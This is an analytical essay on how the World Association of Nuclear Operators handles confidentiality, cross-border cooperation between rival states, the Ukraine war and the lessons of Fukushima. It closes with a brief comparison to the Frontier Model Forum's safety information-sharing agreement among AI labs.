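Within six weeks of the Fukushima tsunami, Laurent Stricker, then WANO's chairman, told *Nature* that the industry had been overconfident. According to Physics Today's summary of the interview, *Nuclear safety chief calls for reform* (2011), he suggested that if an operator made no progress on its areas for improvement, WANO should no longer have to keep them confidential.

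An operator that fixed its faults would have lost nothing under this rule, and a chief executive inclined to delay would have had a good reason to hurry. But a manager who doubted that he could pay for a repair would have had a reason to hide the fault from the reviewers. Reviewers might also have hesitated to record findings that could later embarrass their hosts publicly. The rule as summarised also needed a much higher threshold, because reviewers often found the same problems on their return and it could have exposed many plants that were safe but short of excellent.

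The proposal seems not to have been adopted. WANO set up its Post-Fukushima Commission that same month. In June, Stricker (2011), in *Lessons learned, WANO action to improve Nuclear Safety*, told an IAEA conference that WANO needed its members' trust, which he linked to "efficiency, confidentiality, transparency". He still wanted WANO to follow up on members that were not fully participating. In October, members approved the commission's five recommendations. These included better "visibility and transparency", in Felgate's summary, but none of them released WANO from its promise of confidentiality.

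In August 2012 Stricker showed students a list of 15 obligations of membership, in a talk also called *Lessons learned WANO action to improve Nuclear Safety* (2012). Members had to host reviews, for example, and "accept inputs" from WANO and other chief executives about the need to improve. The list did not mention publishing the findings about a member that refused. There is no public sign that the members ever voted on his idea.

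Asmolov wanted to go further. In June 2012 he said at a Russian trade fair that WANO should publish its peer reviews. He had sat on the commission, so he knew what the members had just agreed to. The next year Regaldo, Stricker's successor, said that WANO would not publish them any time soon.

WANO instead focused mostly on sharing more among its own members. By 2018, it was explaining in Nuclear Plant Journal that "visibility" meant telling the public about its mission, while "transparency" meant sharing information within the membership. Outsiders got a new public website, annual reports and the open documents. These make it easier to learn what WANO does, but not whether a particular plant has ignored a warning.

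### A danger across the border

Suppose a review team visits a plant 20 km from a border. It finds that a flood could disable the emergency pumps and that the wind would usually carry any radioactivity into the neighbouring country. The chief executive accepts the findings but says the plant will have to delay new pumps for several years.

If a chief executive refuses to replace pumps at his company's plant, WANO can offer him a support mission and send a team back in two years. Its chairman and other chief executives can also call him, and he has agreed to listen to them. Their pressure is probably WANO's best hope, since the other executives have their own plants to worry about. If he still refuses, expelling his company would not get the pumps replaced.

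A company's own safety overseers can also act. Selting's guideline says they should write to a line manager who has not dealt with a problem, and then to a more senior one if nothing happens. They should also have direct access to the board or the most senior officers. This could work if the chief executive had kept the finding from his board, but not if the board agreed with him.

WANO could also warn other operators about the pumps in an SOER, and the IAEA would see the recommendations. These would advise operators to check that type of pump, but the neighbouring government would not learn from them that this plant had failed the check. A reviewer from the neighbouring country might go home knowing that his own town was in danger. Nothing WANO has published provides for him or anyone else on the team to warn the authorities.

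Engkvist said of the Zaporizhzhia plant, caught in the war in Ukraine, that WANO has no means of negotiating with nations and relies on the IAEA to do so. The danger there was public knowledge, but if confidentiality keeps a fault hidden from the IAEA, the agency can't press a government about it.

An absolute rule is hard to defend in this case, and INPO may have resorted to a leak over Peach Bottom. A written exception would be fairer than a leak, because operators would know the terms in advance. WANO might tell the home regulator about a fault that could release radioactivity beyond the site, after warning the company's board and giving it a fixed time to act. This exception would be much narrower than Stricker's proposal and would not involve publication. Operators would still be somewhat less candid, because interference from regulators is one of the two things Engkvist said they want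 to avoid.

It would also fail where the regulator is weak or answers to the same ministry as the operator. In those cases, WANO would have to inform the IAEA or the neighbouring government. Soviet operators could hardly have joined in 1989 on those terms, because the reviewers they let into their plants might have reported to foreign states.

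## How far the association stood apart from governments

WANO kept its members' reviews away from foreign governments, so it is tempting to conclude that it bypassed the mistrust between states altogether. That claim could mean any of three things:

- no state is a member
- no state reads the reports
- operators need no state's consent to take part.

In 1989, when the Soviet operator was a ministry, each of these was at best partly true:

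| | Private American utilities | The Soviet operator |
|---|---|---|
| No state is a member | True | True only on paper |
| No state reads the reports | The US government did not, but the Soviet ministry could | The US government did not, but the ministry was part of the Soviet state |
| Operators need no state's consent | True for joining, false for exchange visits | False |

Governments also owned some Western members, including Lord Marshall's utility in Britain and EDF in France. But these were companies, while Nikolai Lukonin, who hosted the founding meeting and became WANO's president, was a Soviet minister. An American utility that reported a near miss to WANO was therefore making the report available to the Soviet government.

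The US government had reason to care about that. An internal memo of October 1989, among the US Department of Energy's papers on Soviet plants, reported that the Soviet government planned to put all its nuclear work, civilian and military, under one management. The memo also warned that the Defense Department might object to helping Soviet civilian plants, because the help might also improve how the Soviets ran their military reactors. The memo was about a government programme, but the same objection would have applied to WANO.

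Either the American or the Soviet government could have stopped the exchanges between plants by refusing visas, without changing WANO's charter. In October 1989 the department had to ask the US embassy in Moscow for help with any visas that a Soviet safety delegation might need.

WANO's confidentiality may still have protected Soviet plant managers from another part of their own government, the nuclear regulator. Callan and Brochman (1990) report in *Final Trip Report on Inspector Exchange with the USSR* that the regulator's inspectors could fine individuals on their own authority, and that its regional office reviewed investigations to make sure "that the blame has been properly placed". A manager probably had more to fear from the regulator than from an American engineer. The regulator had much less power over the ministries, which had to agree to any new regulation before the regulator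 could enforce it on them.

### The US–Soviet committee on reactor safety

The American and Soviet governments had begun exchanging safety specialists before the operators met in Paris. An American delegation visited the Soviet Union in March 1987. That October a Soviet deputy minister, Alexander Lapshin, led a 13-member delegation on a two-week tour of the United States. According to the Los Angeles Times, the delegation visited Three Mile Island, two working plants and INPO. Soviet officials saw INPO, the model for WANO, on a government-arranged trip in the same month that utility executives met to plan WANO.

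A memorandum dated 26 April 1988 made this cooperation more regular and led to a Joint Coordinating Committee for Civilian Nuclear Reactor Safety, with working groups on subjects such as fire, severe accidents and operating experience. *Status of US-USSR Nuclear Safety Cooperation* (Taylor, 1990) includes the record of the committee's third annual meeting, in October 1990, which describes the groups' work over the previous year and their plans for the next.

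Several of the groups met on 5–9 June 1989, three weeks after the members signed WANO's charter. Salomon (1989), in *Additional Document to PDR for US/USSR Joint Coordinating Committee*, lists the papers that the Soviet side gave the US regulator before and during those meetings. They included descriptions of three incidents:

- a standby diesel generator that failed to start at Zaporizhzhia 1
- a main safety valve that opened when it should not have at Rivne 2
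- a fire among electrical cables at Ignalina 2 on 5 September 1988.

The Soviet side also supplied its guidelines for investigating and reporting such events, and a paper on unscheduled shutdowns in 1987. Five years earlier, the US regulator had held no information on incidents in the Soviet bloc. In the note, Salomon asked a colleague to put the papers in the regulator's public document room, where anyone could read them. Nobody outside WANO can read its event reports. But the three incidents are a small sample, and the Soviet government chose them.

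As part of an exchange of inspectors, Callan and Brochman of the US regulator travelled to the Soviet Union in July and August 1989 and spent about four weeks at Zaporizhzhia with the Soviet regulator's inspectors. They were in the control room on 20 July when Unit 5 started its first chain reaction.

They also learned about a fault that could affect about 33 reactors of the same design, running or under construction. After a large pipe break, loose fibreglass insulation could clog the screens through which the emergency cooling pumps drew water. In a full-scale test that the Soviet regulator had ordered at Zaporizhzhia, the low-pressure pumps failed within two to ten hours. Tests at other plants gave similar results.

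Like the RBMK's control rod problem, this was a serious weakness in a whole design. Yet Soviet officials described it to a foreign government's inspectors, who called the conversations "exceptionally frank and candid". That weakens the argument that only a confidential body of operators could have obtained such information from the Soviet Union. But these officials were regulators discussing someone else's design, and they were frustrated that they could not get the designers to correct such weaknesses. Unlike a shift supervisor reporting a near miss, they had no mistake of their own to admit.

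Operators could offer help with procedures, training and management that the regulators' exchange lacked. The two inspectors found that Soviet investigations usually blamed individuals and did not look into problems in these areas. James Watkins, the US energy secretary, wanted the people who ran American plants to provide that help. The October memo called the existing cooperation "primarily a passive exchange of information". Under Watkins's plan, senior officials and executives would meet first, followed by plant managers, and the two sides would agree on milestones to measure progress.

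Watkins wrote to Zack Pate that month to ask for INPO's help. His letter did not mention WANO, although American and Soviet operators had joined it five months earlier. He evidently thought a government programme was still needed alongside WANO.

His plan became the committee's Working Group 11. The group met at the Novovoronezh plant in Russia in May 1990, and its training experts met at Diablo Canyon in California that September. These meetings were much like the visits WANO arranged. The committee's record for October 1990 lists the group's topics and future meetings but no milestones, so the government programme may not have pressed the Soviet side any harder than WANO did.

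| Date | Between governments | Between operators |
|---|---|---|
| October 1987 | Soviet officials tour American plants and INPO | Executives meet in Paris to plan WANO |
| April 1988 | The two sides agree a memorandum on reactor safety | |
| May–June 1989 | Working groups meet in June | Members sign WANO's charter in May |
| August 1989 | American inspectors are at Zaporizhzhia | An exchange links Zaporizhzhia with Catawba |
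| 1990–91 | Working Group 11 meets at Novovoronezh and Diablo Canyon | The head of WANO's Moscow centre watches an INPO evaluation |

WANO supplemented the government channel. The committee linked two countries, while WANO linked about thirty and routinely involved the managers who ran the plants. But both depended on the Soviet leadership's new willingness to let its nuclear industry talk to foreigners. If that willingness had ended, the ministry could have left WANO as easily as the Soviet government could have left the committee. Relations between the two states were improving during this period, so it doesn't show whether operators would keep cooperating if their governments became enemies.

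### Energoatom's move to Paris

Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Five weeks later, WANO moved Ukraine's operator, Energoatom, from its Moscow centre to its Paris centre. Energoatom had arranged to leave the Moscow centre more than two years earlier, so the move was not a result of the invasion.

The Paris and Moscow centres reviewed Ukraine's Rivne plant in February 2017, the first joint review by two centres. At WANO's general meeting in London in October 2019, Energoatom's president and the chairmen of both centres signed a memorandum under which the Paris centre would handle all of Energoatom's peer reviews from 2022, according to World Nuclear News' *Energoatom to join WANO's Paris Centre from 2022*. The article does not give a reason. Russia's seizure of Crimea five years earlier is an obvious one, but the Moscow centre's chairman still signed the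 memorandum.

WANO's governing board approved Energoatom's transfer to the Paris Center on 31 March 2022. Interfax's *World Association of Nuclear Operators transfers all Ukrainian NPPs to Paris Center* (2022) quotes Energoatom as saying that the transfer covered all its plants, which had 15 reactors. Six of these were at Zaporizhzhia, which Russian forces had held since early March.

Energoatom would probably have moved to the Paris centre in 2022 even without the invasion. The Moscow centre had agreed to the plan in 2019, though its board representatives' votes in 2022 do not seem to be public. The war may have affected the exact date and how complete the break was, since the memorandum dealt with peer reviews while the board moved the whole company.

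The war clearly caused the Chernobyl plant to leave WANO's Moscow centre. The plant no longer produces electricity but was still a WANO member, and on 6 July 2022 it received approval to move permanently to the Paris centre. Chornobyl NPP's *ChNPP changes its affiliation to the WANO Paris Centre* (2022) explains that the invasion and the Russian army's seizure of the site had made it impossible to stay with Moscow. The plant called the Moscow centre's failure to condemn Russia's conduct the "last argument" for leaving. The centre could hardly have condemned it, because its biggest member belonged to the Russian state. By one account, Slovakia's operator also left the Moscow centre, though this is less certain.

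WANO's loose regional structure helped here. Ukrainian operators could leave the Moscow centre without leaving WANO, and WANO could keep them without expelling the Russian operator. That would have been harder in an association with one headquarters and one team of reviewers.

The split still makes it harder for operators of similar reactors to learn from each other. All 15 of Energoatom's reactors are Russian-designed, so the plants most likely to share their faults include many in Russia. Under WANO's rules, event reports go to every member whatever its regional centre, so a Ukrainian report could still warn a Russian plant. But Ukrainian and Russian engineers are now much less likely to call or visit each other. Outsiders can't tell whether either side has become more guarded in its reports.

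Changing regional centres did not restore full peer reviews in Ukraine. Energoatom's *The SUNPP completes self-assessment using WANO methodology* (2025) reports that the South Ukraine plant had to assess itself using the Paris centre's method because the pandemic and then the war had made full international reviews impossible. It was the first of the company's plants to do so. A self-assessment can find missing paperwork or worn equipment, but it can't replace a reviewer from abroad, who can question habits that everyone at the plant shares, such as skipping a step.

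### The Moscow centre in late 2026

The Russian operator has changed its legal form since 1989, but the state still controls it. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Rosenergoatom*, a presidential decree created the company in 1992, and it took over all of Russia's civilian power reactors in 2001. Since 2008 it has been a joint-stock company within Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation. WANO's Russian member is now a company rather than a ministry, but the Russian government could presumably still read whatever WANO sends the company.

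Accounts of the Moscow centre's position conflict. In an October article about Cosmin Ghiță, a Romanian executive due to become WANO's chief executive in January 2027, the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 (2026) listed WANO's regional centres as Atlanta, London, Paris, Shanghai and Tokyo, without Moscow. This may be a list of offices, since it includes London, where WANO has its headquarters, but Moscow would still be missing.

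WANO's website still had a page for the Moscow centre in April 2024, two years into the war, with a street address and the name of the director, Vasily Aksenov. The page is more authoritative than the Romanian list but more than two years older, and WANO may have changed its structure since.

Russian sources describe the centre as still at work in 2026:

- A three-day meeting at Novovoronezh dealt with keeping repair instructions up to date. Mail.ru (2026) reports that staff came from India, China, Turkey, Armenia and Belarus as well as Russia.
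- Thirteen international experts reviewed the *Akademik Lomonosov*, a floating nuclear plant at Pevek in the Russian Arctic, over two weeks. Rosatom's press release is Atommedia's *The World’s Only Floating Nuclear Power Plant Completes Scheduled WANO Moscow Center*.
- An adviser to the centre led a four-day support mission at Novovoronezh on how managers should observe and talk to their staff. Kommersant (2026) says the experts came from Russian plants and Rosatom's training academy.
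- The Kalinin plant was preparing for a peer review by WANO's Shanghai office, planned for November and December 2026, according to Komsomolskaya Pravda (2026).

These reports mostly repeat what Rosatom and its plants say, and Rosatom has an interest in showing that foreigners still work with it. But they name particular visitors and events, which other WANO members could easily contradict. The Russian operator was very probably still taking part in WANO's programmes in the autumn of 2026, and an office calling itself WANO's Moscow centre was still organising them.

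It is unclear whether WANO's headquarters still counts Moscow as a full regional centre. The Kalinin review could mean that Shanghai is taking over some of Moscow's work, which would fit the Romanian list. But Komsomolskaya Pravda also describes Wang Tingkui, the Chinese specialist who will lead observation of Kalinin's control-room crews, as a representative of the Moscow centre, so the two offices may be sharing the review.

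None of the foreign participants named in these reports came from Western Europe or North America. If that is typical, Russian plants no longer get much of the regular contact with Western operators that the Soviet industry wanted from WANO in 1989. WANO tries to put reviewers from every region on each team, but it can't make a Western company send its staff to Russia during a war.

Rosatom's release on the floating plant also uses the peer review as publicity. It says the reviewers found fewer areas for improvement than in 2022 and quotes the director as saying the result put the plant level with Russia's best. Wahlström and colleagues had warned against this use of reviews.

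### WANO and occupied Zaporizhzhia

Energoatom and its Ukrainian staff kept running the Zaporizhzhia plant for some months after Russian forces seized it. In early October 2022, President Putin issued a decree that put the plant under Russian control. Ukraine called the decree null and void.

WANO's board passed a resolution on the plant at its general meeting in Prague the same month. According to World Nuclear News' *WANO resolution stresses unity in supporting Zaporizhzhia*, the board called for "every effort" to prevent interference with the operator's work. It warned that conditions at the plant might already be making it hard to keep adequate safety margins. The board also promised that no member plant "becomes isolated from the industry". The passages World Nuclear News quotes refer to "the plant operator" without naming a company or identifying who was interfering, wording that both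 the Russian and the Ukrainian members could accept.

WANO could do little to back up the resolution. Its chief executive, Ingemar Engkvist, said that it would normally have scheduled a peer review at once, but could not send a team until it was sure its people would be safe. He said the London office was looking into what other support it could give, and he backed the IAEA's attempt to negotiate a protection zone around the plant. The director general of the IAEA, whose members are states, had already visited Zaporizhzhia in September and was negotiating with both presidents.

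Since then two companies have claimed to be the operator. Ukrinform's *Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant cannot be restarted under occupation* reports that Energoatom says it is the only legitimate one. Russia has set up its own operating company for the plant. Bellona, an environmental organisation, reports that Russia's regulator issued an operating licence for Unit 1 on 23 December, presumably in 2025, since the regulator planned to license the other five units in 2026 and 2027.

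In January 2026 Yuri Chernichuk, the director of the Russian-controlled Zaporizhzhia plant, told the Russian state news agency TASS (2026) that the plant was not taking part in WANO. He blamed a "political decision" by the association over the conflict and said the plant was taking steps to resume full cooperation. WANO does not seem to have given its own account publicly.

A less political explanation, which WANO has not confirmed, is that it still treats Energoatom as the member. In March 2022 the board transferred Zaporizhzhia to the Paris centre as one of Energoatom's plants. If Energoatom is the member, Chernichuk's company has never belonged to WANO, so it has no membership to resume. But the plant has become isolated from the industry, which the board had said it would prevent.

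WANO can't avoid the dispute between Russia and Ukraine. Its members are operators, which normally need a state licence, and both states claim the right to license the Zaporizhzhia plant. If WANO admitted the Russian company, it would in effect accept Russia's claim and might lose Energoatom as a member. While it keeps the company out, the control room crews may get none of WANO's event reports. The plant has lost outside power several times during the war, an emergency of the kind WANO told every plant to prepare for in its first SOER after Fukushima. Other operators could learn from how the crews coped, but Energoatom can't send WANO a proper account because its managers can't enter the control rooms.

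## What the record shows about plant safety

WANO has kept operators from rival states in one association for 37 years, though with some losses. That would matter little if it did not make their plants safer.

Accidents are too rare to show whether WANO has made plants safer. Acton and Hibbs (2012) put the historical rate at about one major release of radioactivity for every 7,500 years of reactor operation in *Why Fukushima Was Preventable*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment think tank. They report that the IAEA's safety advisers think best practice could make such releases about fifteen times rarer. With 440 reactors in the world, that would mean one release about every 256 years instead of every 17. Nobody could confirm an improvement of that size by counting accidents, so WANO counts less serious problems.

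### What WANO measures

WANO has produced figures on plant performance since 1991. Felgate showed three of them to students in Oxford in August 2011, in the same talk in which he counted the silent units:

| Indicator | What it measures | Better when |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned automatic scrams per 7,000 hours | How often the protection system shuts the reactor down unexpectedly | Lower |
| Unit capability factor | The share of its maximum output a plant could have supplied, counting only losses its managers control | Higher |
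| Unplanned capacity loss factor | The share of maximum output lost to unplanned problems | Lower |

The scram rate is the number of such shutdowns per 7,000 hours that the reactor is critical, meaning its chain reaction is self-sustaining. A reactor that runs for 80% of the year is critical for about 7,000 hours, so the rate is close to a yearly count. One scram in 8,000 critical hours gives a rate of 0.875.

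Felgate said the indicators had improved over the previous 20 years. On his charts from 1990 to 2010, the scram rate stays below 2.5 and the median capability factor stays between 65% and 90%. But performance had levelled off in the last five years, and the gap between the best quarter of plants and the worst quarter had not closed.

Plant performance had levelled off once before. In an undated note, probably written around 2000, World Construction Network reported that after years of improvement the figures for capability, scrams, radiation exposure and waste were starting to repeat those of earlier years, and asked whether the industry had reached the limit. The gap that Felgate described suggests it had not, because although the best plants may have had little left to gain by 2010, the worst could still have caught up with them.

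The second plateau makes it harder to credit WANO's peer reviews with the improvement of the 1990s, when they had reached no more than half the plants. WANO made the reviews mandatory in 2006 and finished reviewing every plant in 2010, but the indicators stalled as reviewers reached the last plants. Reviews may take several years to have an effect, or the easy gains may already have been made.

Recent worldwide figures are harder to find. In a statement for the fortieth anniversary of Chernobyl, WANO (2026) said that the margin of safety had improved since the accident, but gave no numbers. The World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, publishes a related measure. Its *Global highlights for 2025* reports that reactors produced 83.7% of the electricity they could have in 2025, up from 82.9% in 2024. Unlike WANO's capability factor, this figure also falls when the grid needs less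 power. It covers only reactors that generated some electricity during the year, so a reactor that stayed shut all year over a safety problem would not lower the figure.

WANO's own indicators also need careful reading. Operators supply the data themselves, and Stricker listed complete and accurate reporting among their obligations in 2012. Most of the indicators are medians, so the worst 100 of 440 plants could deteriorate without changing them. The scram rate is an average of all the plants, so bad performers do affect it.

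Those performers matter most. Meserve, a former chairman of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, wrote in *The global nuclear safety regime* (2009) that nuclear safety is no stronger than its weakest link. By his standard, the persistent gap is a better measure of safety than the rise in the averages. Felgate also reminded the students that serious events were still happening while the averages looked good. One WANO report from 2009 described control rods that had failed to enter a reactor when needed.

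### Other reasons plants improved

Meserve attributed the improvement to more attention to operations, maintenance and training, and to better diagnostic technology and upgraded equipment. WANO works on the first three, so it may deserve some credit. But regulators were also pressing plants on these subjects, and in the United States INPO had been doing so for a decade before WANO existed.

Western governments paid for better equipment and training at Soviet-designed plants in Eastern Europe in the 1990s, at about the same time as WANO's reviewers arrived. A plant that improved after its first peer review may therefore also have had new fire protection or a new simulator.

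Closing a poorly performing plant improves the average without making any other plant safer. Suppose four plants have scram rates of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 4, which average 1.5. If the worst plant closes, the average falls to 0.67, although the other three have not changed. Lithuania closed its two RBMKs at Ignalina in 2004 and 2009 as a condition of joining the European Union, and Chernobyl's last working reactor shut down in 2000.

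The age of the reactors may also have helped. One of Stricker's slides from 2012 compares the start-up and accident dates of six reactors whose fuel melted. Three of the accidents, including Three Mile Island, happened within about four months of the reactor entering commercial service. Far fewer reactors started up in the 1990s and 2000s than in the 1980s, so fewer were going through that early period.

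Owners also had a commercial reason to run their plants steadily. Meserve pointed out that American plants became safer and more productive at the same time, because the same attention to detail serves both. Hausman found that safety improved at reactors sold to competitive companies, which fits this, though Lei and Tsai found a much smaller effect.

Researchers would normally separate these causes by comparing members with non-members. They can't do that here because almost every operator joined WANO.

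### A study that could separate the causes

Plants did not all have their first peer review at the same time. Paks had its review in 1992 and the last plants had theirs by 2010, so a researcher with WANO's data could compare plants already reviewed with plants still waiting. A simple version would fit this equation to every plant in every year:

y = a + c + b × R + e

where

- y is the plant's scram rate that year
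- a is whatever stays the same about the plant, such as its design
- c is whatever affected all the plants in its country that year, such as new regulations
- R is 0 before the plant's first peer review and 1 afterwards
- e is chance
- b is the change that goes with being reviewed.

If b were clearly below zero, it would mean that reviewed plants had fewer scrams than expected from their own past and from other plants in the same country. The researcher would also have to account for events at individual plants, such as a sale or a foreign-funded upgrade, and separately track the plants that later closed.

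A bigger difficulty is that the early reviews were voluntary. Managers who invited reviewers in 1993 were perhaps already improving their plants. WANO could avoid this problem in future by drawing lots for the order of visits within each four-year cycle, and every plant would still get its review.

This method would not measure the effect of event reports, because they reach all members at once. A researcher could instead check whether faults covered by an SOER declined faster than similar faults that no SOER covered. That comparison could still overstate the reports' effect, because WANO tends to write an SOER after a bad run of events, when the number of faults might have fallen anyway.

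WANO already has much of the material for such a study. Dalton (2026) reports in *WANO Increases Ability To Monitor Nuclear Plant Performance And Predict Trends* that WANO now tracks about 60 indicators every quarter and uses machine learning on 35 years of peer reviews to predict which plants will decline. WANO could publish the study's result without naming a plant, but it doesn't seem to have done so. It probably contributed to the improvement in safety, because its methods address the things Meserve thought had improved, but nobody can say by how much until someone publishes such a study.

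### Two floods before Fukushima

Even a good study of scrams would be little help in understanding Fukushima. A back-up slide headed "Should We Have Been Better Prepared?", for Felgate's 2011 talk, listed storms, floods and other outside events that had hit nuclear plants since 1974. Two closely resembled parts of what happened at Fukushima.

On the night of 27 December 1999, a high tide and exceptional winds drove waves over the dike at Blayais, a plant with four reactors on the Gironde in south-western France. The IAEA's *Detailed Description of Relevant Operating Experience* reports that the water ran along an underground gallery and through doors and pipe openings into rooms that held pumps and electrical equipment. Unit 1 still had a working system to remove its heat. If that system had failed too, the crew would have had a little over ten hours to prevent a meltdown. Few of the plant's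 drainage pumps had an emergency power supply, even though a flood and a power cut can happen at the same time.

Five years later, the Indian Ocean tsunami flooded the pump house of the Madras plant in India. One seawater pump kept working until debris clogged its screen, and the staff then used the firefighting system for cooling. The main buildings stood about two metres higher and stayed dry.

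| | Blayais, 1999 | Madras, 2004 | Fukushima Daiichi, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pumps that bring in cooling water | Unit 1 lost two of four | All lost, the last one after some delay | All lost |
| Power from the grid | Partly lost | Kept working | Lost in the earthquake |
| Emergency diesel generators | Worked | Ran as a precaution | Eleven of twelve failed |
| Result | Safe shutdown | Safe shutdown | Three reactor cores melted |

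The details of the grid failure at Blayais come from AESJ, Japan's society of nuclear scientists and engineers. After Fukushima, AESJ counted the flood there among the events with important lessons.

The lessons had reached Japan long before that. The IAEA says both floods became known internationally. The Nuclear Energy Agency, which Japan belongs to, studied the Blayais flood between 1999 and 2001. Japanese industry officials told Acton and Hibbs that the country's safety experts knew about Blayais but had not rigorously re-examined the flood protection of their own plants. There seems to be no public record of what WANO told its members about the two floods before 2011.

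French regulators had already ordered all 19 of the country's nuclear stations to reassess their flood protection, and EDF, a WANO member, had spent seven years and €110 million on the improvements. WANO's chairman in 2011 came from EDF. Tepco was also a member, and EDF could have shown it how to improve its flood protection.

Tepco's own preliminary modelling suggested in 2008 that a tsunami could reach more than 15 metres above sea level at Fukushima Daiichi, where the main buildings stood at 10 metres and the seawater pumps at 4. The company doubted the result and apparently did not follow it up. It told the regulator about it on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

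In its *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013), Tepco admitted that it had made too little use of experience from abroad. It said staff had feared that if they announced a new risk, regulators and local communities would demand excessive measures or a long shutdown. Its nuclear department had also assumed that the plants were already safe and had treated "capacity utilization rates" as management's most important challenge. That measure is very close to one of WANO's own indicators. Meserve was right that good maintenance improves both safety and output, but a seawall costs money and produces no electricity.

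Tepco had learned from the 2007 earthquake at its own Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, which jammed the door of the emergency response office. It afterwards built earthquake-resistant emergency centres, including at Fukushima, and INPO (2012) judged that these filled a vital need during the accident. Tepco evidently found it easier to act on a problem at its own plant than on a flooded basement at a French one, and WANO exists largely to overcome that tendency.

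Modest precautions could make a difference. At Tokai-2, a plant about 100 miles south of Fukushima and owned by another company, workers had nearly finished protecting two pits that held seawater pumps when the tsunami hit. The water flooded the pit where the pipe openings were not yet sealed and disabled the cooling pump for one diesel generator. The other pit stayed dry, which saved the pumps for two other generators.

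### Did WANO fail?

Felgate put that question to the Oxford students in 2011 and to the next year's students too. WANO's official answer was that the accident was not its failure but had exposed gaps in its work. World Nuclear News lists those gaps as emergency preparedness, severe accidents, fuel storage and, "to some extent, design issues".

WANO's reviewers looked mainly at how people ran a plant, with good reason, since by Felgate's count human error had caused 16 of the 23 events that damaged a reactor core. But because of this focus, they did not ask whether the designers had chosen the right tsunami height. After the accident, Felgate still thought a full design review would be outside the scope of a peer review, according to World Nuclear News' *Accident mitigation* (2011).

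INPO describes Fukushima Daiichi on the morning of the earthquake as a plant in good condition, with well-maintained equipment and well-organised work spaces. A review team could have spent two weeks there and left with a favourable impression that was accurate about what the team had examined.

WANO's limited scope is only a partial excuse, because its criteria already covered how well a plant learned from events elsewhere. A reviewer could have asked what Tepco had done about Blayais without judging any design. Perhaps one did ask, and Tepco ignored the finding, but outsiders can't check.

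Acton and Hibbs fault Tepco and the Japanese regulator for falling behind international practice, though they say only that following the best standards "might" have revealed the danger. INPO found that the broader industry had also been unprepared, and that many other stations around the world had prepared for a severe accident about as well as Fukushima had. This criticism is more convincing because INPO is part of the industry and WANO took part in the review, so it also applies to their own members.

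WANO's answer is defensible if its job was to check what its criteria covered in 2010. But its stated mission was to maximise the safety of nuclear plants worldwide, and by that standard it failed. It had visited every station and, if INPO is right, left many unready for the same kind of accident.

### The commission and its twelve projects

WANO's governing board decided on 30 March 2011 to set up a Post-Fukushima Commission, chaired by Tom Mitchell, head of Ontario Power Generation. Its 14 members were current or former industry executives, including a Russian, a Ukrainian and two Japanese, but nobody from Tepco. The commission also had no regulators or people from other industries, although the accident had just shown what nuclear insiders could overlook.

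The commission's five recommendations became twelve projects:

| Project | What it involved |
|---|---|
| Emergency preparedness | Making it a core subject of peer reviews |
| Emergency response | Deciding who does what when a plant has an accident |
| Severe accidents | A guide that plants use to assess themselves |
| Early notification | Short notices to chief executives about events in the news |
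| Fuel storage | Checking that plants can respond if a fuel pool loses cooling or water |
| Design | Checking how plants look after the design features that safety depends on |
| Review frequency | A review every four years instead of six |
| Equivalent reviews | Accepting equally rigorous reviews by other bodies |
| Corporate reviews | Reviewing each company's headquarters |
| Assessment | Giving each plant a confidential score |
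| Visibility and transparency | Telling the public about WANO's mission and sharing more among members |
| Internal assessment | Reviewing WANO's own offices |

In Nuclear Plant Journal (2018), WANO described most of this as routine practice. The work on severe accidents was less complete. Seven years after Fukushima, WANO said it would "soon" add its guidelines on the subject to the criteria reviewers use.

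WANO also stressed that it does not evaluate a plant's design or recommend changes to it. A review team at a plant like Fukushima Daiichi today would look for portable pumps, check that crews had practised for a long blackout and ask whether the plant had followed the SOERs on Fukushima. These precautions might well prevent a meltdown, but the team would still not tell the owner that its seawall was too low. WANO could work within this limit by checking whether operators follow INPO's first recommendation, which is to make a prompt formal assessment when new information casts doubt on a plant's design assumptions. In Tepco's case, that check would have brought up the modelling from 2008.

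### The Tokyo meeting of 2026

WANO held its eighteenth general meeting in Tokyo from 28 to 30 September 2026, with Tepco among the hosts. The theme was "Fostering a Continuous Improvement Culture". World Nuclear News' *WANO stresses importance of collaboration for nuclear growth* (2026) reports that more than 400 people came from 38 countries. About 600 had attended the 2011 Shenzhen meeting that approved the reforms.

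Naoki Chigusa, WANO's chief executive, told members that the industry "continues to deliver strong safety performance" but had to keep improving to sustain it. José Gago, the chairman, called for closer collaboration and more openness in sharing experience. The meeting discussed industry performance trends, but the published account includes no figures, so the public can't tell whether the worst plants have begun to catch up.

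The next meeting will be in 2028 in Shanghai, where WANO is preparing to open a fifth regional centre. In February 2026 Dalton still listed Moscow as one of the four existing centres.

Chigusa also praised the use of artificial intelligence to monitor plants. WANO's system tracks signs such as a growing maintenance backlog and should detect a plant's slow decline sooner than a visit every four years would. It is much less likely to detect a danger like the one at Fukushima Daiichi, where the equipment was in good order but the sea wall was too low.

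## What AI labs now tell one another

AI labs have no equivalent of WANO. The closest is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), given to a US congressional subcommittee by the Forum's director, lists six members: those four, Amazon and Meta. All six are American, so no Chinese lab belongs to the Forum. Like WANO, the Forum does not lobby.

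### The agreement of March 2025

In March 2025 every member signed an agreement to share some safety information. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, sharing is voluntary, only member companies take part, and the information falls into three categories:

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) and tampered training data |
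| Threats | People trying to gain unauthorised access to a model, and their methods |
| Capabilities of concern | A model's ability to help make weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously |

Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use what they receive from one another only for safety and security, for example to improve their tests or detect misuse. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses. The limit makes sense because a lab that describes a dangerous new capability also tells its competitors what its model can do. But it is hard to enforce, since a researcher who has read such a report can't forget it when planning the next model.

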